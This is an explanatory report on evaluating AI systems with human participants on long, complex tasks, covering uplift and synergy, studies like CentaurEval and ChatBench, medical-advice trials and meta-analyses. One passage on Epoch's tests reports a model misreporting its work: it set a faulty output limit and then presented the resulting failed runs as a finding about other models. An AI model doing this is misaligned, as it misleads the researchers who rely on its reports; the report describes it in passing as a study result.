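# Human participants in evaluations of AI on long, complex tasks

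## What a test of the model alone leaves out

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run evaluations to compare their models with rivals', governments to look for dangers, and researchers to forecast how AI will affect jobs. In most evaluations, the system works on a task alone and gets a score. A smaller group includes human participants, who do the task with the system's help, much as people use AI in ordinary life. Including them costs more, and on a long task it can raise or lower the result considerably.

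One of the two designs tests what an AI system can do by itself, and the other tests what people can do with it. A company that wants to leave an AI agent running overnight needs the first kind of test. A hospital buying an assistant for its doctors needs the second, as does a government that wants to know whether a chatbot would help a novice make a pathogen. A more capable model will often be more useful to the people who use it, but no single score can confirm this.

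### The kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, so anyone can run a new model on it and compare the result with earlier ones. An agent evaluation gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a command line and some files, and lets it take many actions before anyone marks the outcome. Both often come with a human baseline, the score that people got on the same tasks, which helps a reader judge whether a score of 60% is impressive. The people and the AI usually worked separately, so a chart comparing their scores doesn't show how well they perform together.

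Red-teaming does put people in contact with the system. Testers, often highly skilled, try to make it do something it should not, such as give instructions for making a weapon, and one success counts as a finding. Red-teaming is therefore a good way to show that a failure is possible, but a much weaker way to estimate how often an ordinary user would run into it or how much that user would gain.

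A human uplift study measures how much an AI improves what people achieve, by comparing people who use it with people who don't. Most such studies are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which chance decides which people, or which tasks, get the AI. Each group compared is called an arm, and the control arm works without the AI under test. People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be keener, more skilled or further behind on their work, and without random assignment researchers can't separate those differences from the effect of the tool. The measured gain also depends on what the control arm may use instead (a search engine, an older model or nothing at all).

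### Three scores and what to subtract from what

A study with human participants can produce three scores. The unassisted score is what people achieve on the task without the AI under test. The model-alone score is what the system achieves with no person taking part after the task is set, although people still wrote the instructions and picked the tools. The assisted score is what people achieve when they are allowed to use the system.

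Two quantities follow from these:

Uplift = assisted score − unassisted score

Synergy = assisted score − the higher of the unassisted and model-alone scores

Researchers sometimes give uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. AI can also make people perform worse, in which case the difference is negative and the ratio is below one. Positive synergy is harder to achieve than positive uplift, because people with the AI have to outperform both people without it and the AI alone.

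In an invented example, people working alone complete 20% of a set of tasks, the model alone completes 70%, and people with the model complete 55%. Uplift is 35 percentage points, so a reporter could accurately write that AI nearly triples people's success rate. The assisted group also scores 15 points below the model alone, so by the formula, synergy is −15 points. A reporter could just as accurately write that people make the AI perform worse, or that humans and AI do not make a good team. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool for staff who will do the work anyway should care about the 35-point uplift. If the manager could hand the tasks over to the model entirely, the 15-point gap matters more.

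Real studies also have statistical uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval is a range that researchers calculate from their data by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeats of the study. Suppose that 60 people worked in each arm of the invented trial, on one task each, and the model made 60 separate attempts. By the standard approximation, the interval for uplift runs from about 19 to 51 points, which is strong evidence of a benefit but only a rough estimate of its size. For the gap between the assisted group and the model, the interval runs from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of 2, so the trial would leave open whether people had made the model's results any worse. With 20 people per arm, the interval for uplift would widen to about 7 to 63 points.

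*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) measured all three scores by testing 45 expert programmers and five language models on programming tasks from 45 templates. The models alone passed 0.67% of the time, the programmers alone 18.89%, and the programmers with AI 31.11%. Uplift was therefore about 12 percentage points, and synergy was the same because the programmers alone outperformed the models alone.

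That result is partly a success for teamwork, but it also reflects a deliberate search for tasks where teamwork would help. Luo and colleagues accepted a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of 20 sample tasks drawn from it, and if each of a set of leading models solved at most 10% of another ten. The near-zero score for models working alone therefore followed from how the tasks were selected. The researchers made the tasks hard for models by using vague requirements, diagrams and old code with little documentation. They also added tedious components to slow humans down, and scoring that rewarded speed. The study does establish that people and models needed each other on some tasks, at least with the models of the time. It doesn't establish how much real programming resembles those tasks, or how often synergy occurs in tasks that weren't selected for it.

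### Why long tasks widen the gap

A person using a model to answer a single exam-style question has little to do. They type in the question, read the answer and decide whether to accept it. They can still make mistakes, but in a limited number of ways.

A long, complex task, as the term is used here, takes hours, days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another, so an early mistake damages later work. The instructions leave choices open, and somebody has to decide what a good result would look like. The task also allows partial progress. A half-finished program or experiment may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on which half is done. Each of these features gives a person a way to change the outcome.

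A person who slightly changes how often a model gets each step right can greatly change how often it finishes a long task. If a task has 20 independent steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task about 36% of the time. If a person catches and repairs half of the errors as they happen, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole task about 60%. If the person instead meddles and lowers the success rate of each step to 93%, the whole task succeeds about 23% of the time. These figures are only a rough illustration, because real steps are not independent and a good agent goes back and corrects its own mistakes.

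When no person is available to answer questions, the test designer has to put everything the model needs into the task beforehand, which removes some of what makes real work hard. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work and expected progress on them to track real usefulness. But they also found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole professions.

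### How models do on long work by themselves

Scores for AI models working alone on realistic work are low but rising fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's update on newer models, reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, about twice the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

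Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round. Six models got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

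*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the standards by which Epoch would judge an employee's work. The researchers are firm that this is still a fail, because they would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a colleague had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier standards, so the figure does not mean that they are 65% of the way to doing the job. They did better on defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models.

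Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six did the staff's work to the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's combined index of benchmark results.

This is about as good as model-alone testing gets, and it is the correct design for Epoch's purpose of finding out whether it could hand the work over. It doesn't show what Epoch's staff would achieve with the same models. Hong and colleagues note that imperfect output can be helpful but that a person still has to evaluate it and fix the mistakes. A designer might need ten minutes to fix a cluttered chart. Someone might have to rerun the experiment with the bad output limit from the start, and would only know to do so if they noticed the problem before believing the result. One piece of work could therefore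 save an employee a day, while another with the same mark could add a week of work.

### The case for testing people and AI together

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that machine-learning researchers should make much more use of "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI solve tasks jointly. They give three reasons. These evaluations would turn development towards helping people rather than replacing them. They would directly measure some qualities that exist only in relation to a user, such as helpfulness and whether a person can understand the system's output. The evaluations can also be harder and more realistic than existing tests.

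A project page on the same proposal, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, sets out the mechanics. The designer has to specify who the human is and what training they may have, what the human and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The page then borrows the economist's production function:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here Y is the performance of the team using model i, K is the computing budget (in tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes) and L is minutes of human time. With no computing, fᵢ(0, L) is the unassisted score, which should be the same for every model. With no human time, fᵢ(K, 0) is the model-alone score. With both, fᵢ(K, L) is the assisted score. The function can also show how much one more minute of a person's time adds, given the computing already used. In the invented example above, adding people to the model lowered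 the score, so the first minutes of human time may have had a negative effect. The Stanford page uses "uplift" for both the human's gain from the AI and the AI's gain from the human, but here it always means the human's gain.

The first of the three reasons is a view about what AI should be for. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) share this view in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, and argue that benchmarks which pit AI against people steer the field towards substitutes for human labour. People who doubt that claim or welcome the substitutes still need the assisted score, because the measurement argument doesn't depend on this view. Model-alone benchmarks seldom reward a system for asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty, or test whether it adapts to what its partner knows. Kulveit and colleagues also cite research in which a model that was more accurate when working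 alone made the human-AI team less effective, because people found the more complex model harder to predict.

The best model is not always the best assistant. *CentaurBench*, a study of seven realistic work tasks, compared models that did the task themselves with the same models writing guidance for a weaker worker. The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and the model that was best at doing the work was outperformed as an assistant on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the worker did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the models. The result is a reason to run the experiment with people, but it can't replace that experiment because the worker was also a language model.

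Few researchers include human participants in their evaluations, and cost is the most obvious reason. Human studies are slow and expensive, and they are harder to reproduce than automated benchmarks. People also vary in skill and effort, which makes the results noisy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concedes that many machine-learning teams have little experience of designing experiments. Kulveit and colleagues propose using cheap model-alone benchmarks for basic screening, stand-ins for human users while a design is changing quickly, and real participants for systems close to deployment. That seems sensible, though it depends on how well the stand-ins represent real users.

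### When the model alone is the right thing to test

Some questions are better answered by testing the model alone. If an agent will answer customers at night with nobody watching, the operator needs to know how well it performs unattended, and a test in which an expert corrects its mistakes would overstate this. Tests of what a system might do if it escaped human control are also better run without a participant. A developer comparing this week's version of a model with last week's needs a quick, repeatable test, and a trial with 120 volunteers is too slow and too hard to repeat.

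An uplift study is also of little use when people can hand a whole task to the model. Epoch, for example, now partly automates a basic chart-making step in its daily work. It dropped that task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try.

Testing a model alone can underestimate or overestimate the risk of misuse, depending on the task and on what the person brings to it. Kulveit and colleagues treat tests for dangerous capabilities as, in effect, tests of a human-AI team, and argue that looking at the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. That could happen if a determined person can get more out of a model than an automated test does. But in the invented example, the model scored higher alone than people did when using it, so a regulator who relied on the model-alone score would have overestimated what people could do with the system.

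## How a person changes the course of a multi-step task

A person working with an AI on a long task repeatedly frames a problem, gives the model context, reads its answer, accepts or rejects it, acts on it, and returns with the next question. Each step can improve or damage the result, and damage often goes unnoticed for several rounds.

### One round of the loop

A person has to form a question from their situation instead of receiving one from a benchmark, and they may ask about something slightly different from what they need to know. Even small differences in framing can change a model's answers. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how models advise patients on seeking care, evaluated 11 models with and without a minimal instruction about the task. With the instruction, several models missed fewer cases that needed a professional, but this shift could also lead them to recommend unnecessary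 care more often.

People may get better results from an agent by giving it a task in pieces. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers use a coding agent on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, mostly in software they had worked on before. Some developers gave the agent the whole issue at once. Others handed it over one piece at a time, which let them catch mistakes sooner, and they succeeded more often. They also wrote more prompts, an average of 11 per issue compared with 7. The developers chose their own approach, so the difference in success may partly reflect differences between the developers and issues in each group.

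People also leave out context that the model needs, often because they don't realise it's missing. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared complete instructions with the same instructions revealed over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task when the instructions were split up. The models guessed at missing details early on, then kept their guesses when the real details arrived. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users in these conversations were passive and never corrected a wrong assumption. An attentive person would sometimes correct one, which might reduce the loss.

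A request can be incomplete without being careless. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions in which developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they went. On a long task, people often find out what they want by seeing a first attempt. They also know things that aren't recorded in any file, such as which old workaround everyone depends on. The developers whom Kumar and colleagues observed put this kind of expert knowledge into 49% of their prompts for new code and 65% of their prompts for revisions, so much of it reached the agent only after a first attempt had fallen short.

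The person has to judge the AI's answer, usually without knowing the right one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an advisor whose reliability the researchers controlled. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people followed the bad assistant at least as readily as the good one. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary assistant's mistakes may well be less convincing.

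Bad advice can also displace knowledge a person already has. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which participants with access to mostly wrong AI advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. Some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. When accuracy earned them money, they relied on the AI less and overruled it more often, so part of the problem was their willingness to check the advice rather than their ability to do so.

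Acting on an answer can supply the missing feedback, such as when a program crashes, a calculation fails to match last year's accounts, or an experiment produces nothing. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers tested or debugged code by hand on 21 of the 33 issues. But if nothing visibly breaks, a mistake becomes part of the project. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early error, such as a missing filter in a database query, can remain in tables, plans and half-finished edits. Later steps reuse these as if they were correct, so the final result can be consistent but wrong.

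The person then has to decide whether to continue, go back or start again. Starting again can rescue a conversation that has gone wrong, but people seem reluctant to do it. Developers in the same study rejected the agent's code changes only 10% of the time and went back to an earlier point in the conversation on only 15% of issues. Over half of their requests for code changes were for refinements to the agent's earlier work. One participant warned that repeatedly requesting fixes could waste time on the wrong approach, and preferred to explain the task in more detail or return to an earlier version.

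### How small effects add up over 20 steps

In the 20-step illustration earlier, one person only repaired errors and another only caused them. Real people do both. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p. A person checks every step, repairs a wrong one with probability c, and spoils a right one with probability e. The chance that a step ends up right is then:

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)c

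The first term covers right steps that the person leaves alone, and the second covers wrong steps that the person repairs. If all 20 steps must be right, the chance of finishing the task is p′²⁰.

When p is 0.95, the model working alone has a 36% chance of finishing the task. A careful partner who fixes half of its errors and spoils 1% of its correct steps raises that chance to 50%. A careless partner who fixes 20% of the errors and spoils 4% of the correct steps lowers it to 20%. The table shows the results for the same two partners working with better and worse models.

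| Model's success rate per step | Model alone finishes | With careful partner (c = 0.5, e = 0.01) | With careless partner (c = 0.2, e = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% | 50% | 20% |
| 99% | 82% | 74% | 38% |

The careful partner makes the best model worse. A person helps only if they repair more wrong steps than they spoil right ones. If p is the chance that the model gets a step right, c the chance that the person repairs a wrong step, and e the chance that they spoil a right one, then c/e must be greater than p/(1 − p). With a model that is right 95% of the time, the person must be more than 19 times as likely to repair a wrong step as to spoil a right one. At 99%, they must be more than 99 times as likely, because so few errors remain to repair. This is a reason to expect the value of human checking to change as models improve, and it may turn negative for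 people who don't learn to intervene less.

Like the earlier illustration, this one assumes that steps are independent and that one uncorrected error ruins the task. It also holds all three rates fixed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use a similar formula for models working alone, then test where it fails. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models had to answer without working through the problem first. Most were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best had made at least one mistake in over half of its runs.

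The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns, and the models became more likely to make new ones, except for those that reason before answering. For the affected models, a person who corrects one step also improves the odds on later steps, so the toy model understates the benefit. Some kinds of error also build up more than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) scored three parts of a long record-processing job separately. Mistakes in recognising duplicates became more common as the job went on, but the model never miscounted the records.

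The toy model's other assumptions don't hold in real tasks either. Agents sometimes correct themselves, and people don't check all 20 steps with equal care. A sensible person concentrates on the few where a mistake would have serious consequences. The toy model's largest omission is that p stays the same whatever the person types. In practice, a vague request or a missing fact can lower the agent's chance of success before there is any answer to check.

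### People seeking medical advice

Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested people and LLMs together in an Oxford-led trial with 1,298 participants. Each participant read medical scenarios from a set of ten, then identified what might be wrong and decided what to do, such as stay at home or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

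When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, and did no better than the control group on either measure. The gap between the models alone and people using them was about 60 percentage points for identifying a condition but only about 12 for choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient.

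In the transcripts, people often described their symptoms incompletely, and the models named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of conversations. Many participants then left correct suggestions out of their final answers. By these rough figures, about half of the drop from 95% to 35% happened before the model answered and half afterwards.

Rewording the cases without involving a patient seems to have a much smaller effect. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer models on 60 medical cases in different formats. Combining patient-style language with free-text answers lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and neither change had much effect by itself. This is only weak evidence that informal phrasing was not the main problem in the Oxford-led trial, because that trial used different cases and models.

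Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, language models that received the same scenarios and talked to the medical assistants. These conversations ended with a relevant condition identified around 60% of the time, far more often than those with human participants, and did not predict where real people would fail. A simulated patient may report symptoms more fully than a person does and is less likely to overlook a suggestion in the middle of a long reply. The human participants were themselves describing symptoms from a written scenario, and a person in pain might know more, try harder or panic.

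### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared people alone, models alone, and people working with a model, question by question. The researchers used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and recruited 650 people for the main study. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the participants, chosen at random, tried each of those nine questions by themselves before chatting. Every correct answer earned a bonus of ten cents. The researchers also ran each model alone on every question 50 times.

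A model's accuracy when working alone was a poor guide to what people achieved with it. The question-by-question correlation between the two was about 0.45, but it should have been around 0.9 if they had measured the same thing, even allowing for the small number of people per question. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. The two models were 25 points apart by themselves, and the gap shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they tried the question first.

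Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user asks roughly the original question and submits the model's answer. Chang and colleagues also examined over 300 conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong that it always answered correctly alone. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In most of them, therefore, the user never received a correct answer. Users often asked a related but different question or left out facts needed to solve a mathematics problem.

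Some people also chose the correct answer on questions that the model they were using almost never got right alone. In nearly half of these cases, the model had supplied that answer during the conversation, so the user's prompts apparently drew out an answer that the benchmark prompt did not. The rest are harder to interpret. Some users will have spotted a mistake in the model's reasoning, but others may have guessed correctly, since there were only four options.

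The AI mostly helped the person, rather than the person helping the AI. Among people who first answered alone, AI assistance corrected 54% of wrong answers and made 10% of right answers wrong. These rates correspond to c and e in the toy model with the roles reversed, because here the AI was revising the person's work. They can't be used to estimate how well a person would correct an AI.

Chang and colleagues also simulated users with GPT-4o, but the simulator overestimated people's accuracy because it didn't reproduce their mistakes. Training it on the real conversations raised the correlation between its results and people's from about 0.4 to about 0.64, which is still much too low for the simulator to replace participants.

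*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, is more favourable to teamwork. It estimates that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, and finds that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, which scored 71% by its count. This seems to conflict with the mathematics results in *ChatBench*, but the two analyses probably use different model-alone scores or weight the subjects differently. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did much better in mathematics when it could write out an answer than when it had to reply with a single letter. Their written-answer method put the two models 25 points apart, whereas Riedl and Weidmann report a gap of 32. Whether people improved on the model's own performance depends on how the model is scored.

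Riedl and Weidmann also find that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at answering questions alone. People whose prompts took account of what the AI knew and needed to know did better when working with it, but not reliably better when working alone. This is an association, and a clear prompt may get a better answer regardless of what the user was thinking.

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people worked with assistants that look up documents before answering, and scored higher than the assistants alone at all three model sizes tested. One plausible reason is that people could change their search strategy when the first attempt failed.

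### What carries over to longer work

The medical trial and *ChatBench* both used tasks that participants finished in minutes, and a bad answer to one question did not affect the next. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The size of the gaps in these studies is therefore a poor predictor of the gaps in a week of work with a current agent.

The ways people lost or rescued answers are more likely to carry over to long tasks, because a person still has to describe what they want, judge answers they could not have produced and remember to use the good ones. However, an agent with access to the project's files can find facts that the person forgot to mention, and each round gives the person another chance to notice a problem, although a missed problem does more damage. Trials with novices on biology tasks lasting hours have also found that the models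 outperformed the people using them, so longer sessions do not automatically close the gap.

### People change as they work

A person's ability to catch errors may decline during a long task. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In each, some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost it without warning and faced three more problems alone. The control group never had AI. All participants could skip problems and lost nothing for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

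| Final three problems | Solved, after AI use | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI use | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI arm could meet that requirement by copying answers. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test taken before anyone had AI. The difference in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Both effects appeared again in the reading experiment. Lower performance after AI use is therefore better established than lower persistence, at least for fractions.

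How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI arm said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control arm. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may come partly from the kind of person who asks for hints, although the groups had performed similarly at the start.

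All of this happened within about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or grows with months of use. In the toy model, if the careful partner's repair rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 after step 10, as they get used to accepting answers, the pair finishes 42% of the time instead of 50%. This is only an illustration, because no experiment has measured such a fall over a long task.

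Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something closer to the skill of checking. Their trial, part of Anthropic's research, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could produce the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

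According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But every AI user completed the second program, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, a skill people need to repair an agent's mistakes. Participants without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves, which may be how they learned.

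Shen and Tamkin also watched how the AI users worked. Four people delegated all the coding. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the control arm. Another four kept asking the AI to find and fix their bugs. They took 31 minutes on average and scored 24%. The groups were tiny and participants chose how to work, so these figures can't show that one way of working caused the better scores.

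Full delegation was a reasonable choice on this task because the assistant could solve it correctly and only the quiz followed. On a project that lasts for weeks, the same person may have to extend that code or explain why it failed. A study that stops timing when the first program runs would record the time that delegation saved but miss any problems it caused later.

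## When people with AI do better or worse than either alone

Individual studies of people working with AI have found opposite results. In the Oxford-led medical trial, people did far worse than the models they consulted, while the programmers in *CentaurEval* did better with AI than people or models did alone. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate an average effect and look for features that might explain the differences.

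### The average across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported scores for humans alone, AI alone and the two together, so that synergy could be calculated by comparing each team with the better of its two members working alone. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

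On average, people with AI scored lower than the better of the two would have scored alone (synergy of −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but higher than people without AI (uplift of +0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). Results varied so much between experiments that neither average is a good forecast for a new case.

The kind of task explained some of the variation. Average synergy was −0.27 in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not (its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48). Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creation tasks. Long, complex work usually involves a lot of creation, so the evidence is most limited for the kind of task most relevant to this report.

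Relative strength mattered more. When people alone outperformed the AI, average synergy was +0.46. When the AI alone outperformed people, it was −0.54. One group of researchers had used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
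| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI's answer over their own. That would explain both rows, but they did not test it.

In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing what the AI had produced. This is a narrow form of teamwork, and it lets the person overrule the AI even when the AI is better at the task. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the person and others to the AI in advance. Their average synergy was positive, but the estimate was far too uncertain to rely on. The inclusion rule also excluded tasks that people or AI could not attempt alone, where teamwork might be most valuable.

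### The reanalysis and what remains disputed

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use the AI. They kept the 370 effect sizes but went back to all 74 papers to record features of each experiment's design, such as whether participants had practice trials. The typical experiment had one session, 30 trials, no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never found out whether an answer was right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

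The researchers then recalculated average synergy for studies with and without feedback, and did the same among studies in which the AI explained its output.

| Studies | Effect sizes | Average synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

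A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model. Only the loss for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. The comparison between studies gives the argument more support. Among studies with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher when people also got feedback, with a credible interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One reading is that an explanation makes an AI's answer more convincing whether or not it is right, and people need to see outcomes before they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

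In October 2026, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the reanalysis, called the 2024 verdict overly pessimistic in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it is not yet evidence that feedback produces synergy. None of the 74 papers assigned some people to get feedback and others to go without, so studies with feedback may differ from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other features from the 2024 analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect held. But the 98 effect sizes with feedback come from only ten papers.

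*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the same team's 2024 work, and average synergy is still negative. It used AI agents to find and pool experiments on generative AI, whereas the 2024 set mostly involved older kinds. Uplift was +0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), but only 171 of the effect sizes came with a model-alone score, so more than 90% of them can't be used to tell whether people improved on the AI. Synergy was higher in teams that divided the work between person and AI, which fits the suggestion from 2024, though this too is a comparison between studies. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody caught.

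Both teams accept that the average effect is negative and blame the way people and AI work together, so they agree on more than the press release implies. Nobody knows how much of the loss would disappear if participants had time to learn. This matters for long tasks because they offer more practice but often worse feedback. A programmer finds out within seconds that a test has failed, while a strategist may wait a year to see a plan fail, and by then the failure will have many other possible explanations. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

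### Skill with AI as a separate ability

A group average also can't show who works well with AI. A participant may score highly because they know the subject, got easy questions or used the AI well. Riedl and Weidmann separated these explanations with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together. They applied it to the *ChatBench* data, in which 667 people answered some questions alone and others with a model.

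For person i and question j, the model has one equation for each condition:

Alone: P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

With AI: P(correct) = σ(κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the person's ability when working alone, and κᵢ is their ability when working with the AI. The question's difficulty for a person alone is βⱼ, and γⱼ is how much the AI changes that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as ability increases relative to difficulty.

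If a hypothetical person has θ = 0.5 and a question has β = 1, their chance of answering it correctly alone is σ(−0.5), or 38%. If κ = 1.8 and γ = −0.2, their chance with the AI is σ(1.0), or 73%. The difference κ − θ is the person's boost from the AI. Riedl and Weidmann call this boost synergy, but it is a form of uplift in the terms used here, since it compares people with AI to people alone. A high κ also partly reflects the quality of the model, so only differences in κ between users of the same model reflect their skill.

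Some people answered only three questions alone, which is too few to estimate their ability precisely. The method is therefore Bayesian, which here means that it assumes people are somewhat alike and pulls extreme estimates towards the group average when they are based on little data. This makes it suitable for describing a population but not for deciding which applicant to hire.

A statistical model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted held-out answers much better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so people who did well alone tended to do well with AI, with many exceptions. The correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability the researchers could measure better, and this higher figure is probably safer to use. Even then, solo ability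 accounted for less than half of the variation in ability with AI.

The AI also narrowed the differences between people. The variance in ability was 59% lower with AI, which is about a 35% reduction in the standard deviation. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the best participants had little room to improve on multiple-choice questions. But a point of solo ability was worth only about half as much when people had the AI, while skill at using the AI was worth slightly more on questions that the AI was good at. An evaluation that recruits experts for their subject knowledge may therefore recruit mediocre AI users, and its assisted score could be lower than the same experts would reach after some training.

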